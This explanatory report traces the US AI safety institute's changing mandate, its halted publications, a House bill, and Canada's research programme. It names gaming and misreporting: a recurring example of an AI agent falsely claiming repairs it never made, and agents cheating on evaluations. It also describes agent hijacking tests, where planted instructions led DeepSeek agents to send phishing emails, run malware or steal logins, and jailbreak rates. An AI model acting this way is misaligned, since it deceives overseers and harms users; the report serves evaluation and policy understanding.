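| Technical research | Perform and coordinate it, on any subject | "Collaborative research" on harnessing and securing commercial AI | Kept, but narrower |
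| Guidance on mitigation | Risks in general | Improving security | Kept, but narrower |
| Agreements with developers | Two, from August 2024 | A written function | Kept |
| Advancing the science of AI safety | First of three goals | No mention | Dropped |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | A founding task | No mention | Dropped |
| Testing environments for outside researchers | A founding task | No mention | Dropped |
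| Assessing foreign systems and AI competition | No mention | A written function | Added |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence | No mention | A written function | Added |

The word "demonstrable" may limit research more than any of the omissions. An institute can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder today to demonstrate that a future model will resist its developers' control. Researchers study that risk partly because nobody can yet show how serious it is. The department did not forbid such work, since the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, but a director who wanted to fund it would have to explain why the risk counted as demonstrable.

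The new functions also treat American and foreign models differently. If the agent that reports repairs it never made has a Chinese developer, the centre can investigate it under the function on covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. If the developer is American, no written function squarely covers the agent. The centre could probably still examine it, but would need a connection to national security or have to rely on the department's general wish to find vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

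### Whether the department gutted the mandate

Observers disagreed about how much the department had changed. Nextgov called it a major change but reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue. The Harvard fellow Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote the day after the announcement that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the secretary promised both that standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would meet national security standards.

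Others saw mostly continuity. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson was also asking Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority, a request that is easier to make for an institution that has kept its mission.

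The administration may have planned an even smaller change. Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported before the announcement that an early draft of the press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities, including international work. This is weak evidence about the final mandate, because only one of Axios's sources had seen the draft. The final name also left out "Safety", so other parts of the plan may have changed too.

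The published functions are better evidence. Under them, the centre kept its evaluations, its standards work and its permission to do research with companies, and it gained a large new subject in foreign models. They do not support the claim that the department gutted the whole mandate. A few weeks later the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, directs the centre to "conduct research" and publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

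The claim is fairer for safety research in general. Under the 2024 vision, a scientist at the centre could have proposed a study of why models deceive their users and cited the institute's first goal. After June 2025, the scientist would have had to present it as security research. However, none of the three texts named alignment research as a function, so the department removed only a general permission that might have covered it.

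The centre has also kept its June 2025 functions under a new name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The order gave the centre its present name but, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six functions almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". The bigger change that autumn may be in management, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

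### Agreements with more developers

The centre extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

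For these tests, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer, and an attacker might find a way round the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre therefore has deep access to American models, perhaps deeper than under the original memoranda.

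The research announced in 2026 has a narrower purpose than that announced in 2024. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to exploratory research "across a range of risk areas", including ways to mitigate the risks. In 2026, NIST described "targeted research" to assess frontier capabilities better and advance AI security. Security research can include mitigation, such as finding ways to stop people tricking a model into obeying them, and NIST expected the agreements to lead to voluntary improvements in products. But a joint project on making models honest would have fitted the 2024 description much more easily.

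The centre has also made agreements with organisations that do not build frontier models. NIST lists a research and development agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and a memorandum under which the centre helps evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy.

### What the centre measured in DeepSeek's models

The centre's best-known published evaluations are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In the first, published on 30 September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

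The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model achieved similar results to V3.1 at 35% lower cost, on average, across 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.

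The differences in security were much larger. The centre ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task, an attack known as hijacking. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole the user's login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

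NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These measurements would have looked odd under the 2024 strategic vision, but the centre's June 2025 functions require it to assess malign foreign influence and the adoption of foreign systems.

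Lutnick used the results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His political use of them is a reason to look closely at the choice of tests, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and an agent that hands over a user's password still has a serious fault.

The DeepSeek evaluation was the first in a series. NIST later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and found that its answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The centre had added questions since the first DeepSeek report, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

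The second DeepSeek evaluation, which the centre published on 1 May 2026, is technically more interesting. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five fields and compares the new model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. These are five of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
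| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard cybersecurity puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The centre found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 came within a few points of Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks, which are public and widely used, but fell well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. V4 may have been trained on the public problems or similar ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on the cybersecurity puzzles, which are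 public. It may be weaker at long tasks that require it to take actions.

To combine the benchmarks, the centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the difficulty. The centre fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted them to a scale on which each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

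GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10 to the power of 460/400). If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. The centre derived the eight-month lag by plotting such scores against release dates. The lag is easier for a minister to understand than a table of percentages, but it depends on which benchmarks are included. The centre committed to a set of benchmarks in advance to avoid picking convenient ones.

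The centre's cost comparison favoured DeepSeek this time. Of the American models, only GPT-5.4 mini was similar enough in ability and price for a fair comparison. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that the centre could use, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre's job includes assessing how the US stands against its competitors, and here it published a result unfavourable to an American model.

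### Whether evaluation of this kind is research

Running the 19 benchmarks on seven models in 2025 was evaluation, as was most of the work on V4. But the centre had to invent PortBench, prepare its 285 cybersecurity puzzles and adapt a statistical method to AI models, which counts as research.

A later evaluation shows why such inventions matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which an agent works through made-up emails, calendar entries and documents that contain hidden malicious instructions. The centre first tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A tester with no other attacks might have concluded that the model was immune. The centre also used its own automated system, which searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight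 models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

The centre also studies measurement itself. In one paper, its staff argue that evaluations of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse the results. The centre has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem similar to that of the agent that falsely reports success. A NIST draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

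All of this is research under a mandate for standards and evaluation, and some of it is as demanding as the work of the UK institute's measurement teams. The two bodies differ in what they do after measuring a problem. The US centre found that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times easier to hijack, but its published findings compare the models without investigating the cause or testing a fix. In its sycophancy study, the UK institute also looked for a cause.

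The centre does publish advice on reducing risks, such as the practices it issued in autumn 2026 for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and evaluation. This is standards work, and it may prevent more harm than many experiments would. But when such advice calls for a method that doesn't exist yet, inventing it isn't clearly among the centre's written functions.

### The consortium loses "Safety"

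The centre's third way of getting research done was its consortium of outside organisations. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it grew to more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited more organisations to join. It also gave the consortium a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology.

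In 2026 NIST removed the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy" from the consortium's stated purpose. In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST had said members would help create a new measurement science to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST kept most of that sentence, including the measurement science, but changed the aim to promoting "the development and use of AI".

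NIST had been dropping the word "safety" for some time before the consortium's name formally changed. A NIST leaflet that uses the name the centre took in June 2025 calls the group simply "an AI R&D consortium". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the formal change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

It is hard to tell how much safety research was lost because of the change. FedScoop reported that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't compare its work before and after. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that much of the earlier work will continue and that activities will "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening.

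The consortium now has six task groups. Four cover draft standards for testing, the annotation of risks, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting AI systems. NIST is restarting a fifth, on chemical and biological security, from the old consortium. The sixth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and will explore "scalable solutions" to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Looking for solutions is mitigation research, so the consortium still has a role in such research even though "Safety" was dropped from the name. NIST justifies the work by saying that intelligence analysts need language models they can use with confidence.

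Members can say little about this publicly. Their amended agreements allow them one prepared statement about the consortium, which says that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science. They may share NIST's own announcements, but NIST's public affairs office must review and clear any opinion article before they publish it.

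## Permission to publish and a basis in law: the US centre in 2026

In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The centre kept its six written functions and its agreements with developers, so its formal mandate did not change. But people outside the government could no longer count on learning what it found.

Publication matters more to the US centre than it would to a regulator. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault can order the company to fix it. The centre can't, so its findings have an effect only if someone chooses to act on them, such as a developer who repairs the fault, a business that picks another product, or a scientist who looks for the cause. The centre can brief developers in private, but most businesses and outside scientists have to rely on what it publishes. Outside scientists are often the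 people who would have to find the remedy, because the centre's own functions largely end at measurement.

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop noted in its June 2026 coverage of a draft AI bill, so the commerce secretary, who set the centre's functions, can also change them. No law requires the centre to publish, so officials can legally stop its publications.

### Executive Order 14409

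President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending computer systems. For example, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches.

Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

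The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order lists the officials the director must consult on this, and NIST is not among them. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, when they design the process, but only as one of several offices. The order doesn't mention the centre.

A developer with a new model would go through the process in roughly this way:

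1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model, and the NSA director decides.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

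All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a licensing or permit system. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days of access instead of 30 (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

The new process overlaps with the centre's agreements with developers, which already covered unreleased models and classified testing. Some administration officials complained that the order assigned the centre's work to a new group, which seems to be true of the work on cyber capabilities.

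The order did not change the centre's work in other fields. The classified process measures only cyber capabilities, while the centre also evaluates chemical and biological risks and looks for foreign influence in Chinese models. The order also does not require the centre to stop publishing.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration was hard to trust as an overseer because it had weakened federal agencies, held contradictory views on regulating AI and was open to outside interests.

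### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Gizmodo, unnamed sources told the newspaper that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The centre would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

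The sources said the reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. They mentioned Anthropic's Mythos in particular. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities. The company released a public version with extra safeguards the same week as the newspaper's report.

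The White House did not publicly explain the halt. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The account of the instruction therefore depends on anonymous sources. Still, a senator took it seriously enough to write to Cairncross about it, and five months later the Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

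The word "pause" suggested that publication would resume once the new process was running. The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and the White House finalised the voluntary framework that month. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework. At that point, outsiders could not see the results of the government's tests or the terms on which companies submitted their models.

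The halt covered only some of what the centre writes. The centre still issued its guidance on incidents in autumn 2026, for example, but such guidance doesn't cover how a particular model performed.

### Senator Budd's case for resuming

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. He addressed his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He sent copies to the NSA director and four other senior officials, including the commerce secretary.

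Budd argued that American AI companies already work with a competitive field of outside researchers and testing organisations, and that open findings help all of them. He saw the centre as the government's main means of supporting that field. His other argument was about China. The centre had published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and its evaluations of DeepSeek had shown businesses which security faults to avoid. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), also presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

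He also supported the order's aim of securing critical infrastructure, called the NSA's expertise critical, and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with the data that models learn from. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and did not ask for the NSA to give up its role. He asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

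Budd may have overstated the NSA director's power in writing that the order lets the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order expressly lets the director decide only which models are covered, and the departments are to share assessments "as appropriate". In practice the NSA would probably strongly influence both decisions.

### How much secrecy the security argument supports

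The officials' concern makes the most sense for test details. A report that includes a working method for getting a model to plan a cyberattack gives that method to every reader. Secret test questions also stay useful longer because developers can't train their models on them.

These are reasons to withhold the questions and the successful attacks, but an institute can withhold both and still publish its results. The Canadian institute argued for this arrangement in 2026. A company choosing a model can use the US centre's own figures on the hijacking of DeepSeek's agents, for example, without seeing any of the planted instructions.

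Some results, though, are dangerous to publish even in summary. Suppose the centre found that one freely downloadable model was much better than the others at helping novices grow a pathogen. An attacker could learn from a one-line summary which model to download, and nobody could recall the copies. The centre would then have a good reason to warn other agencies and say nothing in public, at least until those agencies had prepared.

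Secrecy is harder to defend when the information is available elsewhere. The UK institute had published its cyberattack results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks earlier. If an allied government publishes such results, an American halt withholds less from attackers than it seems to, but it still deprives American researchers of a second measurement to compare with the British one.

Withholding results also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside statisticians can dispute the centre's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags because the centre published the benchmarks it used. In a classified process, only people with clearance can dispute an estimate, and they may be few and busy.

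The reported reasons therefore support reviewing each evaluation before publication, and sometimes keeping the whole result secret. They do not obviously support pausing all public model reports, including those on Chinese models whose faults the administration had been eager to publicise the year before. Officials may have had reasons they could not share. A general pause may also have been easier to run than case-by-case review while three departments were building a new process.

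### Three heads in four months

The centre lacked settled leadership when the instruction came. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Burns was reportedly pushed out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described the same events as a change of plan about who would be director. A correction to that article withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre altogether.

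Chris Fall took over the same month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In May, Fall described "independent, rigorous measurement science" as essential to understanding frontier AI. About a month later, his centre was instructed to stop publishing its measurements.

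Fall resigned in July. The Commerce Department told Axios that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would also serve as the centre's acting director. In Axios' *Scoop*, a department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

No public account links Fall's departure to the halt, and the department's explanation may be true. Either way, the turnover is a problem for research. A director who stays three months can approve evaluations staff have already planned, but can hardly start a new line of work and defend its budget. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

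The centre remained important during these months. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had raised the centre's standing as a way to judge whether a new model was a real advance in cyber or other capabilities. Officials could want its assessments but prefer not to make them public.

### The new name and the line to the White House

The centre owes its latest name to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that the agency has since updated, cites the order as the reason for its own change of wording. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had the new wording on its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, the day after the order.

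The centre's functions stayed the same, so the new name had little direct effect on research. But the executive branch had now renamed the centre twice in 16 months without a vote in Congress, and a commerce secretary could rewrite its functions just as easily.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. This fits the earlier report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House.

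Critics of the arrangement feared that political appointees would influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and would soften or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped instead for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

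Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different parts of the mandate. A small office that the president's staff consult every week may well get a larger budget and easier access to models. But those staff could also see an unwelcome result before anyone else and ask for changes. An informal reporting line makes such a request harder to trace than a formal one, because there may be no written record of who reports to whom or on what.

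There is no evidence so far that the White House has altered a finding, but with publication halted, outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

### The bill to write the centre into law

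The Republican Jay Obernolte and four House colleagues from both parties had already proposed a firmer basis for the centre on 18 June, nine days after the Journal's report. Their bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, bringing back the abbreviation CAISI.

The US House of Representatives draft of 16 June gives the centre three general activities: measuring the risks of AI systems, helping companies and agencies exchange information to reduce those risks, and keeping the US ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. A longer list of duties follows, but the only research programme the draft expressly requires is "measurement research", to understand and benchmark what AI systems can and cannot do over time.

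The bill would nevertheless allow more than measurement, because the director would have to "evaluate and improve" security measures against misuse, including protections against jailbreaks, planted instructions and tampering with models. Improving a protection is mitigation research if nobody yet knows how to do it. The centre's present functions cover improving security mainly as a topic for guidelines.

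The list does not include alignment research, but a determined director could justify some. The centre could evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and any potential flaw. This wording would cover an American AI agent that falsely reports having repaired a program. Under the functions of June 2025, the centre would need to find a link to national security. Studying how to train the agent to be honest would be harder to justify, because the director would have to rely on the general aim of American leadership in research, or on a clause that allows any other action needed for the centre's activities.

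The House Science Committee widened the centre's research functions when it considered the bill on 25 June. *Full Committee Markup* records that members added "explainability and interpretability research", meaning work on how a model arrives at its outputs. This could help explain why an agent lies, which a failure rate alone cannot do. They also added standards for AI agents and a duty to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, which the UK institute's directors would raise with their prime minister in November. The committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to none.

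The bill and the executive order would put different people in charge of similar decisions:

| | Executive Order 14409 | House bill, draft of 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models count as frontier models | The NSA director | The centre's director, through a published definition |
| What the tests cover | Advanced cyber capabilities | Risks to national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
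| Who can see the results | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | The public, if the centre's director chooses |
| How developers take part | Voluntarily | Voluntarily |
| How it could end | A president revokes it | Congress repeals it, or it expires after five years |

The bill doesn't settle how the two systems would fit together. A model could be "covered" for the NSA but not for the centre, or the reverse.

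### What the bill would protect

Under the bill, the centre's director "may" publish an evaluation when the director considers it appropriate. This would formally move the decision from the White House to the centre, but the director could still choose to publish nothing. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so an administration could look for someone who shared its views on secrecy.

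The centre would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company. These rules should make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models. They could also lead to disputes over whether an embarrassing test result is the centre's own finding or reveals something the company supplied in confidence.

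Other provisions are stronger. The centre would have to publish its standards and guidelines. The commerce secretary would have to report to committees in both chambers each year on international competition in AI, gaps in the centre's staff, and new capabilities that might affect national security. Congress would still be owed these reports if the White House halted publication. The director could also send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, and would be included in any White House interagency process on AI policy. This would replace the centre's informal line to the White House with a formal one.

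### $20 million and 15 experts

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million. An authorisation only sets how much Congress may spend, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less.

Obernolte considered the funding in his own bill "insufficient" for the number of duties it imposed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million a year in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

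The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be even higher than in the proposed amendments, but he did not want the committee to endanger the bill's later progress. The low sum thus seems to come from legislative caution more than from a belief that $20 million is enough.

The limit on technical experts applies only to the 15 people who could be hired under a special authority, which bypasses the usual federal rules on hiring and pay and allows salaries up to the level of the vice president's. The commerce secretary could appoint as many ordinary employees as necessary, but the centre would use the 15 special posts to compete with AI companies for scientists. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, because the right number was not clear.

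The protection would also be temporary, because the section would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the centre would lose its statutory basis in January 2032, about eight months before the end of the last year for which the bill authorises money. Five years is long enough for a serious research project, but scientists hired near the end would have little job security.

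### Where the bill stands

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had passed committee over the summer, including H.R. 9363, had reached the House floor. There is no sign of a vote since then, so H.R. 9363 appears to be still awaiting one in early December 2026.

The draft Great American AI Act would also write the centre into law, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, the sum Obernolte had withdrawn from his own bill. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would establish the centre under its 2025 name and let NIST hire technical experts under special rules until 2035. Obernolte and five colleagues also introduced a broader bill on federal oversight of frontier AI. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*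 (2026).

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

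## Research done by others: Canada and Japan

Canada and Japan both founded institutes that depend on scientists at other organizations. The Canadian institute pays for research, much of it at universities. The Japanese institute mainly brings together ministries, companies and national research institutes that have their own staff and money.

### How Canada divided the work

The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The industry ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) hosts it. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the ministry a small part of the scientific work. A dedicated office there would oversee the research agenda and deal with foreign partners, while two other organisations carried out research.

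The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the "investigator-led" stream, in which scientists propose their own projects. CIFAR is a non-profit organisation that supports researchers in many disciplines and leads Canada's national AI research strategy. The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, carries out "government-directed" projects, which address official priorities such as cybersecurity or are done with other countries' institutes.

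CIFAR's share is C$27 million, more than half the original budget, which leaves C$23 million for everything else, including the ministry's office and the NRC's projects. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* dates the CIFAR agreement from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The agreement's expected results are general: research should give policymakers knowledge they can use, bring universities and companies together, and help train and keep skilled people in Canada.

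The Canadian institute is as clearly allowed to look for remedies as the British one. It was founded partly to drive the development of measures against the risks of advanced AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, lists the research priorities for 2025–26 as assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the world, and "developing new techniques to make AI systems safer". The last of these is mitigation research. Canada therefore let its institute cover a wide range of subjects but gave most of the experiments to others.

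The institute's web page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, also mentions in-house expertise, joint testing with foreign institutes, and guidance for developers and users. The institute has signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. It helped test models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in evaluations led by Singapore and the UK.

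### Who sets the questions and who picks the projects

In the NRC's stream, the government chooses the research questions. The ministry and the NRC work under a memorandum of understanding, and by late 2025 they had started 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks and evaluations. For example, the ministry could ask the NRC to find out why an AI agent reports repairs it never made, and federal scientists would do the experiments. This is close to in-house research, except that the scientists work for a different federal body.

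In CIFAR's stream, the institute sets broad priority areas, CIFAR turns them into a call for proposals, and researchers then choose their own questions and methods. CIFAR used the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the first priorities, according to Brooks (2024) in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*.

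CIFAR's October 2025 call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, gave applicants some choice of topic. They had to explain how their project addressed the AI safety institute's priorities, which included AI alignment, synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound) and better ways to assess and oversee risks. But CIFAR also welcomed topics the call didn't mention. An advisory council and outside experts scored the proposals, giving 35% of the marks for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' record and for feasibility, and 10% for the team's mix of disciplines. They gave no separate marks for how closely a project matched the government's priorities.

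The advisory council originally had 11 members, including the programme's two scientific directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). The members came from universities, CIFAR, the NRC and Canada's three national AI institutes, and none came from the ministry. The ministry can therefore influence CIFAR's programme through its priorities and funding, but its officials don't sit on the council that judges the science.

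The field is small enough that the same people appear in several roles. Bengio led the report that guided the first priorities and then received one of the first ten grants. Another went to Sheila McIlraith, a member of the council. Funders commonly handle such conflicts by keeping members out of decisions on their own proposals, and the outside experts in the 2025 call are a further check. Still, a country that relies on its leading AI safety researchers both to advise a programme and to carry out its research will have trouble keeping advisers and grant recipients separate.

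Researchers in CIFAR's stream also seem to have considerable freedom to publish. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the results would generally be public and open source, so that outsiders could examine them. The October 2025 call requires grant holders to report their main findings to CIFAR and present them to the council, but doesn't require them to get the ministry's approval before publishing. An instruction like the one that stopped the US centre's model reports would be hard to apply to professors at a dozen universities, who do not work for the government, but easier to apply to the NRC or the ministry's own testers.

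### What the first projects study

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced four rounds of awards:

| Announced | Awards | Money for each | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 projects | C$100,000 for one year | Misinformation, language models, and safety in uses such as laboratories and programming |
| November 2025 | 2 research networks | C$700,000 over two years | AI-generated evidence in court, and AI's treatment of different dialects |
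| February 2026 | 4 projects | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | Alignment |
| March 2026 | 8 projects | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | The social sciences and humanities |

The first two rounds came to C$2.4 million, and *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives the same total for 2025. The next two rounds brought the awards to a little over C$4 million for 24 projects. That was about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million, when roughly a third of the agreement's term had passed. The rest was not necessarily idle, since CIFAR has other costs to cover and some projects may receive extensions. But the programme had either started slowly or was saving a good deal for later.

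*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects, most of which aim to produce a remedy. Bengio's team is training AI to look for hidden reasons behind what people say and to estimate how accurate its explanations are. The researchers hope to turn this into a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Such a guardrail might catch the agent that lies about its repairs, if it could tell that "the agent is hiding a failure" explains what happened better than "the repair worked".

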